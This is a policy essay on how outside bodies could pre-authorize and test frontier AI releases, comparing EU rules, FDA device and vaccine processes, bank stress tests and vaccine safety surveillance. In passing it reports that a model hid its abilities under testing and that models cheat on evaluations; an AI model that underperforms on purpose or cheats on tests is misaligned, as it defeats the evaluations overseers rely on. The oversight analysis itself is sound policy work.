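Developers have already written something like advance conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Nine also stated conditions for halting a deployment.

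The thresholds for biological weapons show how these conditions are worded. Anthropic's applied to a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's applied to a model that could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. OpenAI promised not to deploy models above that threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized".

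Words like "significantly", "meaningful" and "sufficiently" require judgment, and under these policies the developer mainly makes that judgment. Microsoft defended qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science of risk assessment is still young. That is a fair defense of using them inside a company, where experts can discuss a hard case for as long as they like, but an outsider with a week can't check a model against the word "meaningful". Even well-informed readers can disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's early warning threshold. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied more on benchmark scores, which outsiders can check more easily.

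California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but developers still decide what it commits them to. All twelve policies also allow revisions, so a developer that finds a threshold inconvenient can change it, though in California it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

To turn a threshold of this kind into pre-authorization, an oversight body would have to specify a test and a passing score, and have someone outside the company decide whether the model has passed. It would also have to prevent the developer from changing the threshold while a release is pending.

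### Europe's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers who sign it lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out on July 10, 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

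For each major risk, such as help with cyberattacks, three conditions must then hold. The developer must not reasonably foresee a "materially different systemic risk scenario". The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's "within a negligible margin of error", although the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And there must be no known differences between the models that could foreseeably "result in a material increase in the systemic risk". The Code also tells developers to allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

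If a model qualifies, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators, who would otherwise have to be given adequate time (the Code's example is 20 business days). The developer also doesn't have to update its risk report every six months or publish a summary of it. These exemptions spare the developer a lot of work, and the developer itself decides whether its model qualifies. In its report to the Commission's AI Office, it has to justify skipping the outside evaluation, but the report isn't due until the day of release. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days after release.

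In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos calls the clause broad and gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and applies similar protections to the others, it can treat the smaller two as similarly safe. This seems sensible because smaller models usually score lower on the same tests. Reviewers wouldn't have to examine GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna as closely as Sol, for example. But a new flagship that clearly beats its predecessor on risk-related benchmarks shouldn't qualify.

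The phrase "no known differences" is the weak point, since a developer doesn't know about a difference it hasn't tested for. SecureBio found such a difference in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra only because it tested for one. The rule would be safer if a developer had to run a fixed set of safeguard tests before claiming no known differences, and if someone else could repeat the tests for a few randomly chosen claims.

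| Arrangement | Who sets the conditions | Who checks the new version | Time for the later check | What triggers a fuller review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flu vaccine update | FDA | FDA | Usually a month or two | New process, ingredient, dose or age group |
| FDA device plan | Manufacturer proposes, FDA authorizes | Manufacturer | No FDA review | An unplanned change, or a planned one tested differently |
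| Developer's safety framework | Developer | Mainly the developer | Up to the developer | A model that the developer judges to have reached a threshold |
| EU "similarly safe or safer" rule | The Code | Developer, which reports its reasons to the AI Office | Up to the developer | Higher scores, a new risk scenario or another material difference |

### More time for outsiders

The best argument for pre-authorization is that it lets a wider range of people take part. Independent experts took nine months to draft the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that contains this rule, and revised it over several rounds with comments from developers, civil society and other experts. A patients' group or a hospital association can say what kind of failure it fears most without seeing a confidential model.

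The FDA took even longer over its device plans. It says it published a discussion paper with 18 questions in April 2019, consulted a committee of patients in October 2020, and issued draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024. An AI body can't spend five and a half years on its conditions, but it could run a six-week consultation twice a year, with each round covering every release in the following months.

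Even when many people help write the rules, they may still have no say in how a regulator applies them. The public could comment on the FDA's guidance, but each manufacturer works out its own plan with the agency in private. The agency does recommend publishing a summary of the planned changes, the testing methods and the required performance. An AI oversight body should publish at least that much, leaving out the test questions.

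### A new ability with no agreed test

Conditions written in advance cover only the dangers their drafters thought of. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, cites a 1937 American drug disaster. The manufacturer of a liquid medicine for strep throat checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine passed those checks, but nobody had tested whether it was toxic. It contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people.

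AI developers test for far more than that manufacturer did, but a new model may have an ability that nobody has a test for. The FDA's rule for the patient alarm is right in principle because it requires full review of a new ability even when all the old scores are fine, but it works only if someone notices the ability. A fixed set of tests won't reveal it, so an oversight body should reserve a day or two of each quick check for experts to explore the model without a script. This would be far less thorough than a full review, but it might uncover an unexpected ability.

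*Certified Safe* proposes writing the conditions later, while the model is still in training. The regulator would list what the model must satisfy, the developer would plan an experiment for each item, and both could take account of early results. The conditions would then fit the actual model better than ones based on its predecessor. But every model would need its own conditions, which would bring back much of the workload of case-by-case approval. *Certified Safe* names writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments for it among the main obstacles. The extra work is probably worth it for a flagship model with major new abilities.

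### Five small updates

A model can also change a great deal without failing a check. Suppose a fully reviewed model scores 30 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability, and the agreement lets an update through if it scores less than 5 points above the previous version. Five updates that each add 4 points would all pass, and the score would rise to 50.

| Update | Score | Rise over the previous version | Rise over the reviewed model |
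|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 38 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 42 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 46 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 50 | 4 | 20 |

Every update passes, so with one every eight weeks, after 40 weeks the model would be 20 points above the only fully reviewed version. This can happen without the developer gaming the rule, although a developer that wanted to avoid review could split one large upgrade into five smaller ones.

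The remedy is to also compare each update with the last fully reviewed model. If the agreement also capped the total rise at 10 points, the third update would go to full review, and if it passed, its score of 42 would become the new baseline. The FDA's patient alarm example uses this kind of fixed baseline, comparing every update with the original device.

Hip implants show what can happen without one. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant in 2005 because it resembled earlier implants, many of which the agency had cleared for resembling still earlier ones. The agency didn't require a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR implants in 2010, after too many had needed replacing. By then, surgeons had put them into about 93,000 patients.

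Random error in the scores makes the problem worse if the agreement only forbids a statistically significant rise. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 2.8 points (2 × √2), so a measured rise has to exceed about 5.5 points to count as significant at the usual 5% level. A true rise of 4 points would pass that mark less than a third of the time, so comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a series of small rises. Five such rises would add up to 20 points, which a comparison with the original version would almost always detect.

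The baseline can also move because the rest of the world changes. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline stays fixed as AI improves. The test in Meta's policy was how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. If "uniquely" means compared with everything else on the market, several developers could each release a slightly more dangerous model without any of them crossing the threshold. Anthropic made a similar comparison with other models when it defended Fable 5 in June. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to recall one product, but it would be a poor rule for an industry because each release raises the baseline for the next.

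### Expiry dates and surprises

A total limit works only as long as the test still measures something important, so conditions set in advance should expire. The chairs who led the drafting of Europe's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release 13 flagship models in that time. The chairs also warned that one of the law's main criteria for identifying the most advanced models, the amount of computing used in training, could soon apply to hundreds of models. A pass mark should instead last six months, and the body should retire a test sooner if models start getting nearly perfect scores.

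When conditions expire, releases should go back to full review until the parties agree on new conditions. Otherwise a developer that likes the old conditions has no reason to negotiate. The European rule covers a related case. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. That is too long, because OpenAI could release three more flagship models in that time.

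A surprising result should trigger a full review even if the model passes. Before testing begins, the developer and the oversight body would each write down the range of scores they expect. Suppose both expect 32 to 36 on the hacking test, any score below 40 passes, and the model scores 39. The model has passed, but both parties understood it less well than they thought, which weakens the case for a shortened check. Developers can already make such forecasts, since the European Code calls for them to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk.

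A developer could avoid surprises by forecasting a very wide range, so the agreement should cap the width. If the cap is too low, random error will send harmless updates to full review, and the process will no longer save time. The parties could set the cap by measuring how much the reviewed model's score varies over several runs of the test. Unexpectedly low scores should also count as surprises, because a model may be hiding what it can do, as GPT-6 Astra did when researchers pushed it to.

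## Examining a whole industry by a fixed date: bank stress tests

Comparing each update with the same developer's last reviewed model shows whether that developer's safeguards have weakened, but not which of five developers has the weakest safeguards, because each has its own baseline and often its own tests. Bank supervisors had a similar problem in early 2009, when investors couldn't tell which large American banks were in serious trouble. The supervisors gave the 19 largest banks the same test at the same time. They aimed to finish by the end of April but published the results on May 7.

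### How a stress test works

A stress test uses a hypothetical recession, called the scenario, that is much worse than supervisors expect but still plausible. In the 2026 test run by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices by 58%. Statistical models estimate each bank's losses and income under those conditions over nine quarters. The losses reduce the bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

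Supervisors then divide the remaining capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets and compare the ratio with a minimum, 4.5% for the main American measure. They publish each bank's result. A bank that falls short has to raise money or pay less to its shareholders.

Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of loans and $12 billion of capital, and every loan has the same risk weight. In the scenario, banks lose 4% on their mortgages, 6% on their business loans and 20% on their credit card balances.

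| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| Business loans | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Credit card balances | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Losses in the scenario | $6.2 billion | $12.6 billion |
| Income before those losses | $2.7 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Capital left | $8.5 billion (8.5%) | $3.4 billion (3.4%) |
| Result against a 4.5% minimum | Passes | $1.1 billion short |

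Both banks start with a ratio of 12%, so someone glancing at their accounts would rank them equal. The example keeps each bank's lending at $100 billion throughout. The Federal Reserve also assumes that lending stays constant, so a bank can't pass by planning to stop lending in a recession.

### Ten weeks in 2009

The Treasury announced the American test on February 10, 2009, and three supervisory agencies began work on February 25. The 19 companies tested held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system, according to Bernanke (2009), *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, said that more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists took part, or about eight for each bank.

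The agencies already supervised these banks, so they didn't have to recruit staff or negotiate access. The banks also did some of the work by estimating their own losses under the common scenario. The supervisors challenged those estimates using their own models and the other banks' estimates. If 18 banks expect to lose around 8% on a type of loan and the last one expects 3%, the examiners can check that bank's estimate first.

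On April 24 the supervisors published their method, and on May 7 they published results for each bank. Ten of the 19 banks needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital. Bank of America had the largest gap, $33.9 billion. The banks had seen their results beforehand and argued about them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Bank of America's first figure had been above $50 billion. Some reductions were legitimate, since banks had earned or raised money after the test's starting date, but outsiders couldn't tell how much of the change came from lobbying.

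The supervisors could announce such large gaps because public money backed the banks. Taxpayers already had a stake in all but one of the 19, and a bank that couldn't find private investors within six months could get capital from the Treasury. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, argues that this backstop played a big role in the test's success. Without it, announcing that a bank was $33.9 billion short could have started a run. Nine of the ten banks raised the money privately. By November the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity, the Dallas Fed (2009) reported.

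Bank shares recovered after the results, and the price of insuring large banks' debt against default fell to its level before the worst of the crisis. Barr calls the test "remarkably successful", though he was at the Treasury at the time and is partly judging his own side's work. The recovery can't all be credited to the test, because the Federal Reserve was also buying mortgage bonds on a huge scale that spring, and accounting changes in April had reduced the banks' reported losses.

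Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014) provide the best evidence that the stress test gave investors new information, in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*. They found that investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares in banks with larger gaps than expected fell relative to the market. Investors therefore learned from the published amounts, and would have learned little from a list of passes and fails.

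### Why the European tests passed failing banks

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010. Seven failed, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, both passed. Four months later the Irish government, which had guaranteed its banks' debts, had to ask for an international rescue. In March 2011 the Irish central bank retested four banks with outside consultants and found that they needed €24 billion in additional capital, more than half of it at Allied Irish Banks.

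The next European test, in July 2011, gave the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia a stressed capital ratio of 10.4% against a pass mark of 5%. In October, Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it.

| | US, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Banks that failed | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total gap | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Losses on government bonds | Not a major concern | Only on bonds held for trading | The same, plus some provisions for other bonds |
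| Published for each bank | Gap and losses by type of loan | Results and, for most banks, government bond holdings | About 3,000 figures |
| Money behind a failing grade | US Treasury | Mainly the bank's own government | Mainly the bank's own government |

The American scenario wasn't extraordinarily harsh, since it assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and the actual figure was 9.3%. But it included a further steep fall in house prices, which was what investors feared, and it implied loan losses worse than those of the 1930s. By 2010 investors in Europe mostly feared a government default. Neither European scenario included one, and both tests assumed that banks would get their money back on most of the bonds they meant to keep.

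That assumption made a large difference. In December 2011 European supervisors valued government bonds at market prices, raised the pass mark to 9%, and found a capital shortfall of €115 billion, up from €2.5 billion in July. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the higher pass mark accounts for part of the increase.

Dexia also got into trouble because it relied on short-term borrowing and ran out of cash when its lenders stopped renewing their loans. The test measured a bank's capital rather than its access to cash, so Dexia might still have passed if the scenario had included a harsher recession.

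The 2011 test did handle disclosure well. Its results listed each bank's holdings of government bonds by country, so analysts could apply their own loss estimates. An AI oversight body should likewise publish each developer's underlying scores where it safely can. If its overall grade turns out to be wrong, outsiders can still use those scores to identify the weak developer.

These differences occurred together, so no one can say how much each contributed. Money probably mattered most because it influenced the other choices. American officials could choose a severe scenario because they had money to support any bank that failed the test. European officials who included a government default in their scenario would have been assuming the financial collapse of the same government that was supposed to rescue the banks.

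### From judgment to a formula

The American test became annual in 2011. For its first several years, the Federal Reserve could stop a bank from paying dividends either because its projected capital was too low or because its planning was poor. In 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan even though the bank's projected capital was above every minimum, because it doubted that Citigroup could project losses across its global business. Banks complained that such judgments were subjective.

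In 2020 the Federal Reserve dropped the objection to poor planning and introduced the stress capital buffer, which turns each bank's test result into an extra capital requirement:

buffer = starting ratio − lowest ratio in the scenario + one year of planned dividends

All three are percentages of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer can't be lower than 2.5%. If Bank A in the example plans dividends of 0.5%, its buffer is 12 − 8.5 + 0.5 = 4%. Adding the 4.5% minimum gives a requirement of 8.5%. If the bank's capital falls below that level, limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses apply automatically.

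An automatic penalty is harder to lobby against than an examiner's opinion, and a bank can see what penalty a failure will bring. But the formula leaves out anything the models don't measure. The Federal Reserve could no longer reject a bank's plan because of the kind of weakness it had found at Citigroup, and had to deal with such problems through ordinary supervision.

Tying capital to the test also exposed it to legal challenge. Trade associations for the banks sued in December 2024, arguing that the public should be able to see and comment on any model that sets a legal requirement. The Federal Reserve responded with *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), which published the equations and coefficients of its 21 component models and proposed inviting comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. A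 change counts as material if it could move one bank's projected ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points or the average bank's by at least 0.1.

The Federal Reserve's board adopted the changes by six votes to one on September 30, 2026, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. A second rule averages each bank's results over two years. It takes effect in 2028, and the Federal Reserve expects the reforms to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

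A little algebra shows where a cut of that size could come from. If *x* is a bank's result in a given year, the average changes from one year to the next by

(xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/2 − (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂)/2 = (xₜ − xₜ₋₂)/2

or half the difference between two results two years apart. If results bounce around at random, the typical yearly change is half as large as before. If a bank is getting steadily riskier, though, the average rises just as fast as the results do and is always half a year behind. AI models' abilities have been rising steadily, so averaging their scores would mostly produce an outdated number.

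### A test that could not change the outcome

In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep every bank's existing buffer until 2027 while it considered the comments. It still ran the 2026 test. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion in the scenario and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%. Campbell (2026) notes in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform.

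No buffer would have changed even if the fall had been three times as large. The 2026 test was therefore a rubber stamp as a way of setting buffers, although it still gave investors and supervisors useful information. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented for this reason and wanted buffers that reflected the banks' latest risks. The majority also had a reasonable concern, as it didn't want to set new requirements with models it might soon revise. But a review can lose its effect this way without anyone abolishing it. An AI body that suspends the consequences of its tests during a consultation should set an end date and keep some power to act on a very bad result.

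### Should banks see the test in advance?

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained of unreasonable year-to-year swings in capital requirements and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process", as quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2025). A bank that can't predict its requirement may lend less. Publishing the models also lets academics and investors find supervisors' mistakes in them.

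Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expects banks to use the published models to find assets whose risks the test underestimates and buy more of them. If many banks buy the same assets, the test creates a new risk that they all share. Banks have already gamed tests whose models were largely hidden. In the late 2010s, some bought cheap short-term insurance against a deep recession like the one in the test scenario. This cut their projected losses by billions of dollars, but in a real downturn the insurance would have become too expensive to renew.

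Barr also worries that each round of consultation could make the test a little easier, because banks will object to any model that overstates their losses but not to one that understates them. He calculated that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its income models to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

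Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, used a mathematical model to study whether regulators should keep their stress-test models secret. They found that secrecy deters gaming but can also deter useful investment, because banks that don't know what it takes to pass become too cautious. Which effect is larger depends on factors such as how much the regulator knows about the bank and how serious the consequences of failing are. The result rules out a general case for secrecy, but it doesn't show which effect is larger for a particular regulator.

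Keeping the models secret doesn't guarantee unpredictable results either. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2016) compared the 2013 and 2014 tests, which took place years before the models became public. For banks that took both tests, projected losses were almost perfectly correlated, so anyone who knew the 2013 results could have predicted most of the 2014 results. Some correlation is expected, since a bank with risky loans one year usually has them the next. But they also found that different scenarios produced very similar rankings, which suggests that the tests covered the same weaknesses every time.

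The worst precedent is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two American mortgage companies that the government took over in 2008. Their regulator published its model in full and then left it unchanged for years while mortgage lending became much riskier. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) blamed the test's failure on the outdated model and a scenario with too small a fall in house prices. Publishing the model might have done little harm if the regulator had kept updating it.

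So the new American rule's slow timetable looks more dangerous than its openness. The board has to publish draft scenarios by October 15, allow at least 30 days for comments and settle the main scenarios by February 15, with results in June. This takes about eight months, while the whole 2009 test took ten weeks. The board also has to answer comments on a material model change before using it, even if the change addresses a new and urgent risk.

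Barr would prefer to separate the test from the automatic requirement. Fixed rules would set most of each bank's capital requirement, and supervisors could keep using scenarios that no bank had seen. Banks would lose some of the tailoring that gives safer banks lower requirements. Banking Dive reported that the Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, called the idea poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

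The Bank of England announced in 2024 that it would run its main stress test every two years instead of annually, leaving room for other exercises in between. That schedule is sensible for large banks that have passed for years and change slowly, but it would be far too slow for frontier models.

### A common test for AI developers

An AI oversight body could run a common test twice a year. Each developer would release about three flagship models between tests, so the test can't replace reviews of individual releases. But it would give reviewers a fully tested, comparable baseline for each developer, which individual reviews don't provide. Reviewers could then quickly check later updates against that baseline.

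At the 2009 ratio of eight people per company, a review of five AI developers would have about 40 people. That is probably too few to finish in ten weeks, because the reviewers have to produce much of the evidence that bank examiners found in the banks' accounts.

The body would have to decide which model to test. If it announced in advance that it would test models in use on March 1, a developer could keep its most worrying model out of use until March 2. The Federal Reserve's proposal avoids this problem in the part of its test that covers trading. The Fed can choose any date in the 12 months up to the end of September, and tells banks its choice by October 15. Because the date has already passed, banks can't adjust their books for it. An AI body could likewise name a date from the past three months and ask for the most capable model each company was using internally that day. Developers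 would have to keep copies of their models and usage records, which should be easy for them.

Every model would then face the same scenario, such as a criminal group with a working jailbreak and $50,000 trying to break into a copy of a hospital's network within a week. The testers would use the same software, time limit and rules on cheating for every model and report how often each one succeeded. Shared scoring matters because METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Comparable results would also have let outsiders judge whether the government had reason to treat Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI in June 2026.

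Hospitals and power companies could help choose such scenarios months ahead, because they know which failures would hurt them most. The body should expect comments to favor easier tests, as Barr fears banks' comments will. Developers have the resources to argue at length that a test is too hard, while few hospitals will write in to ask for a harder one. The body could balance this by paying a few outside experts to argue for harsher scenarios and by publishing its replies to both sides.

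The type of scenario, the scoring rules and the pass mark can be public. The exact network and its weaknesses must stay secret until after the test, or developers could prepare for them, as banks did when they bought insurance against the recession in the Federal Reserve's scenario. Once every developer has finished, the body can publish the tasks that wouldn't help attackers and write new ones. The government's classified cyber benchmark also keeps its questions secret, but the public can't use it to compare developers.

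The consequence of failure also has to be ready before the test. In 2009 a failing bank had six months to find capital and knew where to go if it couldn't. The developer of a failing AI model could restrict it to vetted users, as Anthropic already does with Mythos, until the developer fixes the problem and the same testers confirm the fix. Failure should be easier to declare for an unreleased model than it was for a bank, because customers can keep using the previous version. Withdrawing a model that businesses already depend on is much harder, and the plan should set how long they have to switch.

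### No agreed measure of loss

Bank supervisors can add up losses on mortgages, credit cards and government bonds because all of them are measured in money. Lenders usually estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt the bank would then lose, and the amount owed. For a $200,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss if the borrower defaults, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × $200,000 = $1,600. Past recessions provide thousands of similar loans to check these estimates against.

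In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the formula to AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the damage spreads. Suppose one action in a million is harmful, each affected computer costs $10,000 to repair, and the damage reaches 200 computers. The expected harm is $2 per action. But if each of the three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 cents to $54. Nagaraj and Lee describe their own numbers as illustrative and call calibration against real data the central open problem.

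Even with good numbers, AI developers would have no equivalent of capital. A bank with an extra $10 billion can absorb $10 billion of losses from any source, including one that nobody predicted. A developer can set money aside for compensation, but this won't retrieve instructions for a weapon after someone has copied them. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if review can't intercept an irreversible action, detecting it later can't make up for failing to prevent it. The proof wouldn't apply to a system that holds risky actions for human approval, because review could then intercept them.

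They also warn that many agents built on one model share its faults, so adding agents doesn't spread the risk. The American bank stress test has a related gap, because it doesn't model how several large banks in trouble would weaken each other. An industry-wide AI test that examined five developers separately would miss what happens when thousands of companies rely on the same faulty model.

For now, an AI body would do better to set a separate threshold for each danger in the test's own units, such as the share of attempted break-ins that succeed. It also shouldn't let good results offset bad ones. Bank A's income can cover its mortgage losses, but a model's refusal of every dangerous biology request doesn't make it less able to break into a hospital's network.

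## Watching after release and pausing on a signal

A common test run twice a year would leave outside reviewers without new evidence for months while millions of people used the models. Vaccine safety teams can't wait that long, because some side effects are too rare to show up before release.

In late 1998, American doctors began giving babies Rotashield, a vaccine against rotavirus. By July 1999, they had reported a worrying number of bowel blockages. More than 500,000 babies had received at least one dose before the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. Studies later found that the risk of blockage was over 20 times higher in the 3 to 14 days after vaccination. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) says that this case, and the slow recognition of heart risks from the painkiller Vioxx, persuaded US agencies to look for harm themselves in near real time.

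### Weekly checks without constant false alarms

They built the new system on the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC and several health care organizations had started in 1990. The Datalink connects vaccination records to later diagnoses. According to HCSRN's *Vaccine Safety Datalink*, 11 organizations now supply health records. For weekly monitoring, each site sends a few figures, such as how many people got a vaccine and how many of them then had a seizure. The teams choose in advance which diagnoses to watch.

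Frequent checking raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a team tests for an increase every week for a year, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The real figure is lower because each week's total includes the earlier weeks, but it is still far above 5%.

The Datalink first used a sequential test that required the team to specify how large an increase in risk to look for. Davis recalls that the same data could give opposite answers depending on the size chosen. If a vaccine raised a risk by 20%, a test for a 20% increase would signal a problem, while a test for a doubling would favor no increase.

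The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this by estimating the size of the increase from the data. The Datalink has used this method, the maximized sequential probability ratio test, ever since. Let *c* be the number of cases so far and *μ* the number expected if the vaccine has no effect. When *c* is greater than *μ*, the statistic is

c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

and otherwise it is zero. With 10 cases where the team expected 3, it comes to 10 × ln(10/3) − 7, or about 5.0. This is the logarithm of a ratio, and it means that 10 cases are about 154 times more probable if the vaccine multiplies the risk by 3.3 than if it does nothing.

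The team declares a signal when the statistic reaches a threshold set before monitoring began. The threshold rises with the planned length of monitoring, measured in expected cases. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017) gives a threshold of 3.63 for a period with 20 expected cases and 4.32 for one with 1,000. Each threshold keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5%. A statistic of 5.0 is therefore a signal in either period.

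With the 3.63 threshold, 9 cases would have been enough for a signal. A single test at the 5% level would have needed 7, so being able to look at any time requires two more cases. The sequential test can also produce a signal after one case if it comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three cases lowers the threshold from 3.63 to 3.29. For a vaccine that doubles a risk, this raises the chance of detection from 92.1% to 93.6% and slightly shortens the average time to a signal.

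The 5% figure covers only false alarms due to chance. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011), in *Active surveillance for adverse events*, reviewed three years in which the Datalink monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. At 5% per outcome, chance alone would be expected to produce one or two false alarms. The teams got ten signals, and nine were spurious. Besides chance, the causes included poor estimates of the expected rate, unsuitable comparison groups, and changes in how doctors recorded diagnoses. Three signals a year is few enough to investigate, but automatically stopping a vaccine each time would have been a mistake.

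### One signal that held up and one that faded

The confirmed signal came from a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Davis reports that children who received it had about twice the risk of seizures as children who got the chickenpox vaccine as a separate shot (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). Almost all the seizures were from fever. After further analysis confirmed the finding, the CDC recommended separate shots for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months, unless parents preferred the combined vaccine.

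In late 2022, the Vaccine Safety Datalink picked up a possible increase in strokes among people aged 65 and over after Pfizer's updated Covid-19 booster. The CDC and the FDA announced the signal in January 2023 but didn't pause the booster. According to *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines*, the signal weakened over eight weeks. Strokes had been unusually rare in the comparison period, 22 to 42 days after vaccination, which may have made the stroke risk in the first 21 days look higher than it was.

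*Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination* (Xu, Sy and colleagues, 2024) then studied 4,933 stroke patients in one large health system. The stroke rate in the 21 days after Pfizer's booster was 0.90 times the rate at other times (confidence interval 0.73 to 1.12). The rate was higher over 42 days in people under 65 who got a flu shot on the same day. But when the researchers read that group's medical records, they could confirm only 24 of 37 strokes, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. That increase could still be real, but the study did not confirm the original signal, which was about people over 65.

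### Ten days without the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use on February 27, 2021. By April 12, Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, according to *A Review on Current COVID-19 Vaccines*. The FDA and CDC knew of six recipients, all women, who had low blood platelets and clots in the veins that drain the brain.

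Six cases in 6.8 million doses is less than one in a million, but the combination was so unusual that doctors expected almost none. If the agencies had used the sequential test with a threshold of 3.63, six cases would have been a signal as long as the expected number was below about 1.5 cases. The cases came from individual reports to the national Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). A system like the Datalink could easily have missed them, because at one case per million doses, a million monitored recipients would have produced only one case on average.

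On April 13, the CDC and FDA recommended a pause. They also warned doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, the usual drug, because it could make the condition worse. Similar cases after the AstraZeneca vaccine in Europe had already shown what to look for.

The CDC's vaccine advisory committee, ACIP, held an emergency meeting on April 14. It ended without a vote because several members wanted more information about who was at risk, so the pause continued by default. The delay made some people harder to vaccinate. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, note that many local programs had been using the single-dose vaccine for homeless and homebound people, who are hard to reach twice.

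Two groups of specialists met a total of five times during the pause. When the committee met again on April 23, it had data on 15 confirmed cases from 7.98 million doses, about twice the earlier rate. Thirteen were in women aged 18 to 49, and three of the 15 patients had died. The committee also had estimates of what the vaccine would prevent over one month, compared with no vaccination.

| Per million doses | Women aged 18 to 49 | Women aged 50 and over |
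|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 hospital admissions prevented | 297 | 2,454 |
| Covid-19 deaths prevented | 6 | 394 |
| Expected cases of clots with low platelets | 7 | 1 |

The committee voted 10 to 4, with one member recused, to keep recommending the vaccine for all adults. The four who voted no said they wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women. The agencies lifted the pause that day, and the FDA added a warning about the clots.

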